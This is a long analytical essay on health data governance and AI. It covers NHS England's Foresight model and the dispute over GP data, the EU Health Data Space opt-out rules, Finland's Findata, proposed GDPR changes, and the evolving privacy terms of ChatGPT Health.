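The national version used only coded records and left out doctors' notes. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data ran from November 2018 to December 2023 and held more than 10 billion events, about 175 per person, of over 40,000 types. The developers' counts vary. *Foresight-SDE*, a conference poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

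The developers hoped to identify people at high risk early enough to help them, forecast demand for hospital care and simulate clinical trials on a computer. In a set of slides titled *Foresight*, Ellershaw (2025) listed three aims for the project: to show that the NHS could train AI on national data, to show that the model could predict the direct and indirect effects of Covid-19, and to start a debate about how the NHS should use its data to improve care for all patients.

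### Inside the secure data environment

The Royal Free sent its records to DeepMind, and I-MED sent its scans to a joint venture. In a secure data environment, the records stay put and the researchers come to them. For Foresight, the process went roughly like this:

1. NHS England loaded the records into the environment. It replaced each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code that was the same in every dataset, so that a person's GP history and hospital stays still joined up.
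2. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of a charity called Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), arranged access for the researchers. Only approved researchers could work on the records, and they could not take them away.
3. The researchers trained the model inside the environment on computing power supplied by Amazon Web Services and Databricks. NHS England says that neither company could see the records, the model or its outputs.
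4. To take out any result, even a table of averages, the researchers had to ask a checking service. Its staff look for figures that could expose someone, such as a count of two patients with a rare disease in a small area.
5. The trained model stayed inside. The British Heart Foundation said that it would remain under "strict NHS control", like the data.

Meta had no part in any of these steps, although the developers built Foresight on Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that Meta gained no access to patient data. According to Ellershaw, the team used Llama's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), but started with random values instead of the ones Meta had trained. Foresight therefore learned only from the records, and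 the team had no reason to send anything back to Meta. Foresight has 243 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the smallest version of Llama 2.

Keeping the model inside the secure environment is a sensible precaution because it may have memorised some of its training data. It was trained on about 40 events for every number in the model, so it can't have stored most of the records, but it could still have kept details of unusual ones. Researchers can test for this by trying to make a model reveal such details. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint from a British campaign group for medical record privacy, objects that the project had not worked out how to prove that the model contained no personal data.

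medConfidential would keep such models permanently inside the secure environment. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should take out only the knowledge they gain, as the RECOVERY trial did when it showed which Covid-19 patients did better on the steroid dexamethasone. Doctors can check and challenge a finding like that, but not a model made up of millions of numbers.

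Keeping Foresight inside the secure environment suits research better than the clinical use its developers hope for. The model can't be used to warn a doctor about a patient unless the health service either allows it to run outside the environment or sends the patient's record in. Using the secure environment postponed that decision, which NHS England would have to make before Foresight could help to treat anyone.

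### What Foresight has shown so far

The developers have not released any results for the national model because they lost access before they had asked to take the scores out of the environment. Before the pause, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, used them to predict Covid-related outcomes and run a first round of evaluations. This account comes from a paper they posted in August 2026, as quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*.

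The planned tests were reasonable. According to Ellershaw, the team meant to predict patients' risk of about 1,500 diseases during 2023 and in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection. It would compare Foresight with a simple statistical model that uses a patient's codes but not their order. It would also check the predictions separately by age, sex and ethnic group.

medConfidential says the developers have "no evidence of success" and asks what the praise in the May 2025 press release was based on, since it included quotes from two cabinet ministers. If the team had results, the group argues, it should have put them through the checking service before telling anyone outside, and if it had none, it had nothing to announce.

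This is a fair criticism of the publicity. The press release mostly said what the model "could" do, but NHS England's case study says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery", and nobody has published a result that demonstrates them. The criticism is much weaker when applied to the model, because Epic's similar model did well on its tests and Foresight's scores apparently exist but have not been released. NHS England could settle the matter by having the checking service release a table of the scores, which need not reveal anything about any patient.

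### GP records collected for Covid-19

In 2020 the health service began collecting GP records from across England for research and planning related to Covid-19. medConfidential describes the collection as the entire coded GP history of every patient who had not opted out at their practice. GPs are legally responsible for the records they hold. NHS England had said that requests to use this data would be reviewed by a professional group that included members from the British Medical Association (BMA), which is the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP).

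Foresight seems to have bypassed that review. HDR UK had approval from 2020 for a broad project on Covid-19 and heart disease. Its own board, with members of the public involved, approved individual studies within that project, and Foresight began as one of them in 2023. medConfidential accepts that a fast route was reasonable in an emergency, but found no sign in the published minutes that the professional group or NHS England's data advisers had considered Foresight.

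The doctors' bodies told Pulse that they had not known GP data was being used to train an AI model (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). On 29 May 2025 their joint committee emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator. The RCGP (2025) said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have permitted. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. It told Pulse that patient privacy was "central to this project".

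NHS England also shut down HDR UK's approval route in June and sent the studies still waiting for a decision to its own advisers. According to medConfidential, the advisers' minutes show that they did not support most of these studies, although HDR UK had already approved them. This suggests the approval route was at fault as much as Foresight.

It is less clear whether Foresight was Covid-19 research. The team tested it on outcomes related to the pandemic, and its agreement with NHS England limited the model to Covid-19 research. But only the second of the three aims in Ellershaw's slides was about Covid-19. The press release focused on heart attacks and preventive care, and medConfidential says the Covid-19 restriction was hardly mentioned until the row began. A patient who heard in 2020 that her GP record would help fight the pandemic would probably not have expected it to be used this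 way.

### What the regulator concluded

The BMA complained to the ICO, and medConfidential sent its own complaint on 6 July 2025. The ICO does not appear to have published its findings. It withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

The available account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, which lost the argument and strongly objects to the result. It says the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, so the complaint about HDR UK lapsed. It also says the ICO accepted Foresight as a Covid-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurances that it was one. medConfidential notes that the developers' 2026 paper directs data requests to an HDR UK address first, which it thinks would not happen if HDR UK had no say over access.

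If this account is right, the regulator reached the same position as in the Royal Free case, where it held the hospital responsible instead of DeepMind. That settles who must answer for the decision but not whether the decision was good, and NHS England's closure of the approval route suggests that it had doubts.

The project was still on hold in September 2026. According to medConfidential, HDR UK has not put it before NHS England's data advisers. The government has issued a new Direction, a legal instruction to NHS England, that allows wider use of the pandemic GP data. This may make the Covid-19 restriction less of an obstacle if the developers apply again, although patients gave up their records under the old promise.

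### Why the national opt-out did not apply

Patients in England have two main ways to limit how their records are used. They can tell their GP practice not to share their record for anything except their own care. Since 2018 they have also been able to register a national data opt-out, online or by phone, to tell the whole health service not to use their confidential patient information for research and planning. The opt-out does not cover direct care or information that no longer identifies anyone, and there are exceptions for public health emergencies.

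DESIblitz reported that the NHS had honoured refusals made through a GP but had not honoured others because the data was "de-identified". An NHS England spokesperson went further, saying that the data was anonymised and that "GDPR would therefore not apply".

That last claim looks wrong. NHS England had pseudonymised the data by replacing names with codes, and under the ICO's guidance pseudonymised data is still personal data. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. NHS England removes her children's birth dates, but the dates of her maternity care stay in her record.

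Those dates identify people easily. medConfidential (2026) calls health events "a shining fingerprint" in every copy of the records. Women in England have about 600,000 babies a year, or roughly 1,600 a day. If half the women who give birth on a particular day have another baby within five years, those 800 or so later births are spread over about 1,800 days, an average of less than one a day. Someone who knew the birthdays of two of a woman's children could therefore often narrow the records to a single mother, and someone who knew three almost always could. Epic shifts patients' dates to make this sort of search harder.

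To use that fingerprint, an approved researcher would have to deliberately break the rules and look someone up inside a system that NHS England controls, so the risk to any one patient is small. But the controls exist because the records could identify people, so they are weak evidence that the records are anonymous.

Even if the data was personal, the opt-out did not necessarily apply, because the two rules use different tests. In its register, NHS England describes this kind of data as anonymised to the standard of an ICO code. The code was written in 2012 under a law that Parliament has since replaced, and medConfidential reports that ICO staff have suggested reassessing reliance on the code. The pandemic exception was a second reason not to apply the opt-out. medConfidential accepts that the exception was legitimate for pandemic work, so this part of the argument depends on whether Foresight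 was really a Covid-19 project.

NHS England could have applied the opt-out anyway. Researchers can't see who has opted out, so NHS England would have had to remove those patients before the team got the data. Removing them and retraining the model would not be difficult even now. Training the full model took four days on eight graphics chips, so the usual objection that retraining costs too much doesn't apply.

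### The case for including everyone

The developers' best argument against leaving people out of the training data concerns rare diseases and small groups. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a dataset of 57 million people will include about 570 patients with it, whereas the data for the earlier Foresight, which covered 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, would have included about 15. The same reasoning applies to small ethnic minorities, who may barely appear in the records of one city's hospitals. NHS England is right that smaller datasets often overlook such patients.

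The British Heart Foundation went further, saying that data on the entire population lets the model make "unbiased predictions", but including everyone does not remove bias from the records. If doctors tend to miss a condition in some group of patients, national records will contain the same mistake, and a model trained on them will learn that those patients rarely have it. medConfidential also noticed that the developers' list of datasets leaves out the one NHS England built to improve its poor records of ethnicity.

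The need for complete records is also a weaker argument against an opt-out than against an opt-in. If one person in 20 opted out, and they were typical of everyone else, the 570 patients would become about 540, which would make little difference to the model. The danger, as with therapy conversations, is that the people who opted out would not be typical, for example if most people with a stigmatised illness refused. The health service therefore needs most people in every group to be willing to leave their records in.

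### Palantir and the rise in opt-outs

Many people's trust in the NHS's handling of data fell in 2026 because of a contract unconnected with Foresight. Palantir, an American data company that also works for armed forces and intelligence agencies, supplies the NHS with the Federated Data Platform. According to Digital Journal's *UK fears grow over AI giant Palantir's health service deal* (2026), the contract is worth about $440 million, and the platform is meant to help hospitals coordinate and manage appointments.

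In July NHS England admitted that its paperwork did not disclose that Palantir staff can see identifiable patient data on the platform (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). That month the National Data Guardian (2026), the health service's adviser on confidentiality, replied to a campaign called Not With My NHS Data with a single public statement because it had received too many messages to answer individually.

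National data opt-outs rose in 2026, and a health minister attributed the rise to mistrust of Palantir. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because patients don't have to give a reason for opting out. Minutes from NHS England's advisers, *AGD minutes 4th June 2026* (2026), record "anecdotal evidence" that objections and opt-outs increase significantly when patients and the public are not adequately involved.

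If the minister is right, much of the protest will not affect the platform, because its main job is to help hospitals run patients' care, which the national opt-out does not cover. If a woman opts out because of Palantir, hospitals may still use her record on the platform, while a cancer study that needs identifiable records loses access to it. The mistrust caused by the contract harms researchers who had nothing to do with it, and they can't win her back with better security.

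The public does not object to this kind of research in principle. In British focus groups, *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* found that trust depended on demonstrable benefit to patients, a suitable custodian and strict access control. Participants also wanted either effective anonymisation or a clear explanation of its limits. Foresight did well on access control but has yet to show a benefit to patients, and the technology minister called its data "anonymised" in the press release.

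medConfidential wants the NHS App to show patients every project that uses their data, and wants the health service to leave out anyone who objects. Had the app done so in 2023, GPs and patients could have read about Foresight and raised their objections before anyone trained it.

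## The European Health Data Space: reuse unless the patient objects

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space* (2025) will open residents' health data, with names removed, to researchers, companies and public bodies unless the resident objects. The rules on this reuse, called secondary use, mostly apply from 26 March 2029. The law also covers care, such as letting a doctor in one country read a record from another.

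Each country must name at least one health data access body, a public office that decides who may use the data and for what. Hospitals, disease registries, medical device makers and the makers of wellness apps will have to supply the data it requests, though the smallest firms are normally exempt. The office will have to publish each application soon after it arrives, and each permit or refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days. This makes doctors less likely to be surprised by a project, as England's GP organisations were by Foresight.

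### One request, from application to results

Suppose a company in Lisbon wants to train software to predict which people with diabetes will lose their sight. The company needs records and eye photographs from hospitals across Portugal.

The company applies to the Portuguese access body. It must name the staff who would see the data and explain what data it needs and for how long, how it would use the data, the expected benefit, and its safeguards. Because it wants individual patients' records, it must also explain why anonymous data would not be enough and give a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, probably its legitimate interests. If it wanted Spanish records too, it would still file one application, but each country's access body would make its own decision.

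The office checks that the purpose is on the permitted list, that the company is asking for no more data than it needs, and that the company's staff and safeguards are good enough. An ethics review is compulsory only if national law requires one. The office has three months to decide and can take three more. If the company needed only a statistic, such as how many patients lost their sight within five years, it could ask for that without handling any patient records.

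Once it has issued a permit, the office asks the hospitals for the data, which they must supply within three months, or six in justified cases. The office or the hospitals remove the records of patients who have opted out and replace names with codes. The office or a trusted third party keeps the key to the codes. The company should normally get access within two months of the hospitals supplying the data, so it could wait up to 8 months after submitting a complete application, or 14 if the office and the hospitals both take extra time.

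The staff named in the permit then work in a "secure processing environment", the law's term for a controlled system like the one that held Foresight. The permit can last up to ten years, and the office can extend it once by up to ten more. The office must delete the data from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

The company may take out only non-personal data, and the access body must check each download. The article on secure environments does not say how to judge a trained model, which may have memorised details of particular patients. Some AI products are clearly meant to come out of the system, since access bodies must report how many their data helped to develop. The Commission, the EU's executive, has until March 2027 to write the detailed requirements for these environments. If the requirements don't include a test for models, each access body may have to invent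 its own, and companies could apply to the most lenient one.

Within 18 months of finishing, the company must publish its results, which may contain only anonymous data. If it finds something important about a patient's health, such as an untreated eye disease, it must tell the office. The office tells the hospital, which informs the patient or the patient's doctor unless the patient has asked not to know.

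### Permitted and forbidden uses

The law reserves three purposes for public bodies: protecting public health, making policy or regulating, and producing official statistics. Anyone may apply for the others:

- teaching in health or care
- scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices
- improving treatment and the delivery of care

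Under this law, research explicitly includes developing products and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, with the aim of benefiting people such as patients and health professionals. Privately funded work also counts. In the United States, lawyers still disagree about whether building an AI product is research.

The law forbids using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, including decisions about jobs, insurance and loans. It also forbids using the data for advertising or marketing, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco, weapons or anything designed to be addictive. Police and prosecutors can't get records this way. A company that uses the data for a forbidden purpose, takes personal data out of the environment or tries to identify a patient faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.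 The office can also shut it out of the system for up to five years.

The bans apply to data obtained through a permit, but once the Lisbon company's model is on the market, an insurer might license it and run it on information that its customers supplied. The bans do not clearly cover this, because the insurer would not be using anyone's record from the Health Data Space, although the GDPR and the EU's AI Act would still apply. Access bodies can attach specific conditions to a permit, and it would be sensible to limit who may later license the model.

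### How the opt-out works

Article 71 of the regulation lets anyone opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and reverse that decision later. This right is stronger than the GDPR's right to object, which normally depends on the person's particular situation and which an organisation can sometimes override.

The European opt-out also covers records that carry a code instead of a name. England's national opt-out did not keep such records out of Foresight, but the European one would have covered them, according to *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026). The EU helped to fund this expert guidance, but it is not binding.

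The right has several limits:

- **It does not reach back.** If the office issues the Lisbon permit on Monday and a patient opts out on Tuesday, her record stays in the dataset for as long as the permit lasts. Misek and colleagues defend this on the ground that nobody could recheck a study if its data kept changing. But it means that someone who never wants to be in a training set should opt out before the first permits.
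- **It does not cover anonymous data.** An organisation that no longer needs to know whose data it holds doesn't have to find out in order to honour an opt-out.
- **It stops at the border.** The opt-out applies to data held in the country that provided the care. A Belgian who has had an operation in France would need to opt out in both countries.
- **It covers only this system.** A hospital can still give records to a company directly if the GDPR and national law allow it, so opting out would not necessarily stop a deal like the one between the Royal Free and DeepMind.

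Countries can decide how finely patients may choose, for example by offering a single yes or no or by letting them exclude only some kinds of data. Countries also decide when children can choose for themselves. Until then a parent chooses, and the parent's choice stays in place unless the child later changes it. Misek and colleagues suggest that countries write to young people once to tell them this.

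No one has to notify patients individually that a project is using their data. Patients will be able to look up who has permits and why, but they won't be able to see a list of projects that left them out.

### When a government can override an opt-out

A country may pass a law that makes opted-out records available in some cases. The applicant must be a public body with public health duties, or an organisation doing such work for a public authority. The purpose must be one of the three reserved for public bodies, or scientific research "for important reasons of public interest". The applicant must also justify the override and show that it can't get the data in time by other means.

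The Lisbon company could not use an override to build its own product, but a company that a health ministry hired to build an epidemic-tracking tool perhaps could.

The case for overriding opt-outs is good in an epidemic, when a gap in the data might hide an outbreak. It is less convincing for rare diseases, which the law's preamble gives as an example of research in the public interest. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 450 patients in the whole EU and ten in a country of 10 million, so losing even a few weakens a study. But those patients are also the easiest to recognise in coded records, and may have opted out for that reason. Misek and colleagues want countries to explain any override publicly, including which requests the authorities granted. Patients should learn about overrides before they opt out, or they may think they have refused more than they have.

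### The argument over asking first

The Commission's 2022 proposal gave patients no opt-out. The European Parliament wanted one, along with explicit consent for reusing genetic data and some other sensitive kinds. Some doctors, patient groups and governments also wanted people to be asked first, at least for the most sensitive data. Austria's government pressed for the highest data protection standards throughout the talks, according to Gesund.at's *EU* (2024).

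Researchers and industry feared that requiring consent would leave gaps in the data, since many people never answer requests for it. The regulation's preamble reflects much of this argument. It says that datasets should be "as complete as possible" and that countries can no longer require consent for reuse under the new system.

Under the compromise, everyone can opt out, and countries can set stricter rules for genetic and other molecular data, wellness apps and biobanks (stores of blood and tissue samples with their records). On the most natural reading, a country may still require opt-in for these.

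The exception for genetic data is justified because a genome reveals facts about a person's parents, siblings and children, who have not been asked. But it means the rules will vary from country to country. This will probably most hinder studies of rare inherited diseases, which need to combine genomes from many countries.

### Finland's experience

Finland already has a similar system, under a law passed in 2019. Its permit authority, Findata, handles applications for data from several public bodies, private providers or Kanta, the national digital record service. Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), by a consultancy that uses the data, gives these figures for 2024:

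| Findata in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 316 |
| Decisions made | 340 |
| New permits | 114 |
| Changes to existing permits | 183 |
| Decisions on data requests | 22 |

The last three rows total 319, which leaves 21 decisions, or about 6%. Any refusals of new permits must be among those 21, so Findata turns down few applicants. The figures don't show how many applicants gave up or narrowed their plans before a decision. The median decision took 82 days, just under the three months that the EU law will allow.

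If the EU issued new permits at Finland's rate per head, it would grant about 9,000 a year. Journalists and campaign groups could make good use of a public list that long, but a patient would struggle to work out which projects included her own hospital.

Several groups of users in Finland have also called the law unclear and difficult to apply, according to *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use* by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius. The law was later amended, and since January 2026 it has no longer covered register data for clinical trials, according to *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025), a notice from Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency. The bodies that review a trial now also decide whether it needs the data.

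Finns have had no unconditional opt-out, only the GDPR's right to object. Finland therefore shows that a permit office can handle the workload, but not how many people will refuse once they can do it in a few clicks. The Commission must report on that by March 2033.

### What exists in late 2026

None of the deadlines for secondary use has arrived yet:

| From or by 26 March | What happens |
|---|---|
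| 2027 | Countries name their access bodies. The Commission sets the application forms and the requirements for secure environments. |
| 2029 | Reuse begins for most data, including health records, insurance claims, registries and wellness apps. |
| 2031 | Reuse begins for genetic and molecular data, clinical trials, research surveys, and social and environmental influences on health. |
| 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join. |

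The Commission has asked for comments on draft technical rules for HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national offices, according to forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission*. Work on sharing records for care is further along. On 23 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* reported a Commission measure on how countries will share clinical records. The measure is meant to let people download their own records for free in a standard format.

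### The 2026 changes to EU data law

The EU is also revising the GDPR, on which the Health Data Space depends. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Parliament's political camps still disagreed widely in October and that the Parliament is likely to settle its position in February 2027.

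The Digital Omnibus package does not amend the Health Data Space. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Arendt, does not list it among the laws to be amended or repealed. But changes to the GDPR could still affect it.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that a record would not count as personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the patient. A company in the Health Data Space works on coded records without the key that links them to patients, so it could have argued that the opt-out, which covers only personal data, did not apply. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, and the member states have decided to keep the present definition.

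The member states do want to write into the GDPR that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI without consent. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). For the Lisbon company, the change would make only one part of the application easier, because the company would still need a permit.

The Commission also wants exceptions to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data, including health data, so that developers can train AI under certain conditions, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*. This proposal could matter more because, if a broad version becomes law, some developers may be able to get health data without a permit. Those developers would not have to work in a secure environment or follow a patient's opt-out under Article 71.

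## ChatGPT Health: patients who connect their own records to a chatbot

Since July 2026, adults in the United States have been able to use ChatGPT Health to link their hospital records to OpenAI's chatbot and ask it questions about them. Users choose to connect their records, whereas nobody asked the patients whose records went into Streams, Cosmos or Foresight, and a public office will decide who may reuse records in the European Health Data Space. But OpenAI has changed its rules three times since the first users agreed in January, and the latest change lets it train its models on conversations it had promised not to use for training.

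### From the hospital portal to the chatbot

Suppose the woman with the kidney test wants to understand her result. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, she opens Health in the ChatGPT sidebar, searches for her hospital, signs in to its patient portal (the website where patients read their results) and agrees to release her record. When testing began in January, OpenAI said its partner b.well, a company that connects apps to American hospitals' record systems, makes the link. b.well says that users "explicitly authorize access within ChatGPT".

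The record takes a few minutes to arrive, or longer if she has a long history. ChatGPT then lists her conditions and medicines for her to check, and invites her to add her family's medical history. Her corrections change her ChatGPT profile but not the hospital's record. She can then ask whether her kidneys are getting worse, and ChatGPT will compare the new result with earlier ones.

A patient can choose which hospitals to connect. With Apple Health, which collects data from iPhones and fitness trackers, she can also choose which categories of data to share. OpenAI describes no such choice for hospital records. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for the January version, it warned that the data could include "anything that's in your record" and that people should connect only if they were comfortable with that. A woman who wants help with one blood test may therefore also share notes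 about a miscarriage or a visit for depression. Austria (2026) argues in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* that patients should decide which records an AI sees. Letting them choose which types of record to share would be a good start.

### Why the record leaves HIPAA behind

The ban on obstructing such a transfer comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016. It covers "information blocking", which is roughly any practice likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless another law requires it or an official exception applies. The government had received more than 1,600 complaints about such blocking by February 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Before these rules, patients' access was patchy. Apple and other technology companies had tried to link apps to medical records, but those efforts mostly stalled because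 records were scattered and people worried about privacy, an EMARKETER analyst said in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*

As with other consumer apps, HIPAA covers the hospital's copy of the kidney result but not OpenAI's. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals can use under a HIPAA contract. HIPAA applies to the answer if the woman's doctor asks that version about her kidneys, but not if the woman herself asks the consumer version the same question. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warned in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

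In January, the day after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told a reporter that OpenAI was "only bound by its own disclosures and promises". She added that it "can change the terms of its service at any time" (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026).

Geoghegan exaggerated slightly, because the Federal Trade Commission's rules and some state laws still apply. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that some user data may count as "consumer health data" under the laws of Washington and Nevada. Washington's My Health My Data Act bars a company from collecting health data beyond what it needs for the service a person asked for, unless the person consents to the specific purpose. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and residents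 can sue. Geoghegan's description is close to the truth in states without such a law, because the FTC can punish a company for breaking its promises but has little power to require it to make them.

### From a separate space to any chat

In January, OpenAI gave a small group of early users access to ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT. Health chats, files and memories (notes ChatGPT keeps about a user to personalise later answers) stayed in that space. ChatGPT could use relevant details from ordinary chats there, such as a recent house move, but OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that health information would "never flow back into your non-Health chats". If someone raised a health problem in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving to the separate space. A critic quoted by Healthcare Innovation said that this separation had to be "airtight", especially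 as OpenAI was exploring advertising.

Six months later, on 23 July, OpenAI opened the product to American adults and removed the separation, letting ChatGPT use connected records in any chat. OpenAI's reason, given in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), was that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space. A member of its health team told journalists that the space "really wasn't working", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The team member described the figure as 70% of users, but OpenAI's written figure is for conversations, and a small number of frequent users could account for most of those.

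Either way, the figure shows where people asked their questions, not that they wanted their hospital records available there. Someone who asks for a low-salt recipe in an ordinary chat may not have thought of it as a health question. OpenAI has a fair point that a protected space does little good if people seldom use it, and that a chatbot helping to choose a restaurant should know about an allergy. But OpenAI could have kept the separation and let users bring facts into ordinary chats one at a time.

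As a replacement, OpenAI added a permission prompt, which was the main safeguard of the July design. By default, ChatGPT asked before using connected data in an answer, and the user could allow it once or always. In September, about two months later, OpenAI changed the default for people connecting for the first time. Unless they have changed their general settings for add-ons, they now start on "Allow low-risk actions". This option is listed after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT can presumably read a new user's records without asking each time.

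| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Only in the Health space | Any chat | Any chat, and OpenAI's always-on agents |
| Permission after connecting | None needed inside the space | ChatGPT asks each time, unless the user picks "always" | New users start on "Allow low-risk actions" (since September) |
| Memories from health chats | Stay in the Health space | Can shape other chats | Can shape other chats |
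| Training on the connected records | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use them | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Yes, unless the user turns off model improvement |
| Advertising | No use of health information | No targeting from the records or from chats that use them | No targeting from the records; the health notice is silent on chats |

### What patients gain

OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from the 230 million it reported in January. Without connected records, many of them would have to gather results from several hospitals' websites and type them in. For Blake, an early user with several overlapping conditions, ChatGPT turned scattered notes into a timeline and explained the medical terms. "This has helped me feel less lost in my own health history," Blake said. OpenAI chose the quotation for its launch announcement,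 so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But the benefit is plausible, because a patient with a long illness may see five specialists, none of whom has time to explain how their findings fit together.

The record is about the patient, so a law that let the hospital decide which software she could use to read it would be paternalistic. Many people would paste their results into a chatbot even if they couldn't connect their records. OpenAI encrypts connected records more heavily than ordinary chats and promises not to train on them, so connecting records can be safer than pasting them into an ordinary chat.

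The benefit depends on the answers being right. OpenAI warns users that connected records may be out of date, for example by listing a medicine the user no longer takes. The Future of Privacy Forum worries that a chatbot will flag sound medical judgment as a mistake. Doctors often prescribe drugs, on good evidence, for conditions that regulators have not approved them to treat. A patient who reads that this is wrong may stop trusting the doctor or stop taking the drug.

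Austria describes a lawsuit by Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida who asked ChatGPT about his symptoms for weeks before he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Winters alleges that ChatGPT called a new tenderness "not something dangerous". He sued the day before the July launch and wants a court to pause ChatGPT's health products until independent experts have audited them. He had used an earlier version with no connected records, so his case is weak evidence about how ChatGPT responds when it has a patient's full history, but it does show how much some people rely on its answers.

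### What changed in November

*ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 19 November OpenAI extended the product to Android phones and its desktop app, and connected it to "dots". Dots are agents that keep working for a user between conversations. A dot with access to health data can send unprompted reminders and suggestions.

The agents create new ways for health information to leak. Some American subscribers can have their dot text them through an outside messaging company, with the same memory and add-ons it has in the app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A reminder about a mammogram or an HIV test could therefore appear on a phone where other people can see it. OpenAI says it runs extra checks before ChatGPT sends health information through another connected service, and that it may ask the user to confirm. Attackers may also try to trick an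 assistant that can read records into passing them on.

OpenAI updated its privacy notice on the same day. In July it had said it would not train its models on connected records or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". Under the November notice, it still doesn't train on the records themselves, but it may use conversations that refer to them, and "content derived from" them, to improve its models unless the user has turned off model improvement in the settings. OpenAI also says it may review content.

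A short question can bring much of a patient's record into the chat, because ChatGPT is useful when it repeats and explains what the record contains. Suppose the woman asks whether her kidneys are getting worse. ChatGPT replies that her creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 1.4 since March, that she takes ibuprofen most days for her back, and that this can harm the kidneys. OpenAI has promised not to train on the laboratory report, but it may train on the reply, which contains the report's two most important numbers and facts that were not in the report.

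In July, OpenAI promised not to target advertisements using patients' connected records or the conversations that drew on them. In its November notice, OpenAI repeats this only for the records, which leaves users with a weaker promise. The change isn't evidence that OpenAI uses health chats to sell advertising.

In January, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported that OpenAI excluded health conversations from training "by default". OpenAI's help page promised in one place that the company did not train on health chats, files and memories, and said in another that it did not train on health data "by default". The second wording leaves room for a different setting later. A careful reader might therefore have expected the change to training, but few people worried about a test result will compare two sentences on a help page.

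OpenAI says the change is meant to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". That is a reasonable aim, and real conversations contain muddled questions that no doctor would think to invent for a test. But OpenAI also has feedback from more than 260 doctors, who by January had commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times. It could also ask users to share their health conversations through a separate setting that is off by default, and some would surely agree.

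### Does an old agreement cover a new use?

People who joined in January agreed to put their records in an isolated space. OpenAI partly kept to those terms when it changed the design, leaving early users' chats and files in a separate project with the original limits. Its help page covers those chats and files but not hospital records that people had connected before July.

The July prompts did renew consent for the use of records, and in one respect they improved on the January design. A person who sees a request to use her health data while planning a dinner can judge that particular use, which is far easier than judging a policy. The weakness was the "always" button, because someone who taps it to dismiss the prompt while asking about a rash also agrees to every later use, including in chats about work or money. Since October, US users on every personal ChatGPT plan have also been able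 to link their bank accounts, so ChatGPT may have access to both a person's debts and her diagnoses. The January design would have kept the diagnoses out of a conversation about a mortgage.

It is harder to argue that users agreed to the November change. In July, OpenAI told them that the model-training setting had no effect on chats that used their records. Users who left training on were therefore deciding only about their other chats, such as those about recipes or travel plans. In November the same setting began to cover health as well, without these users making a new choice.

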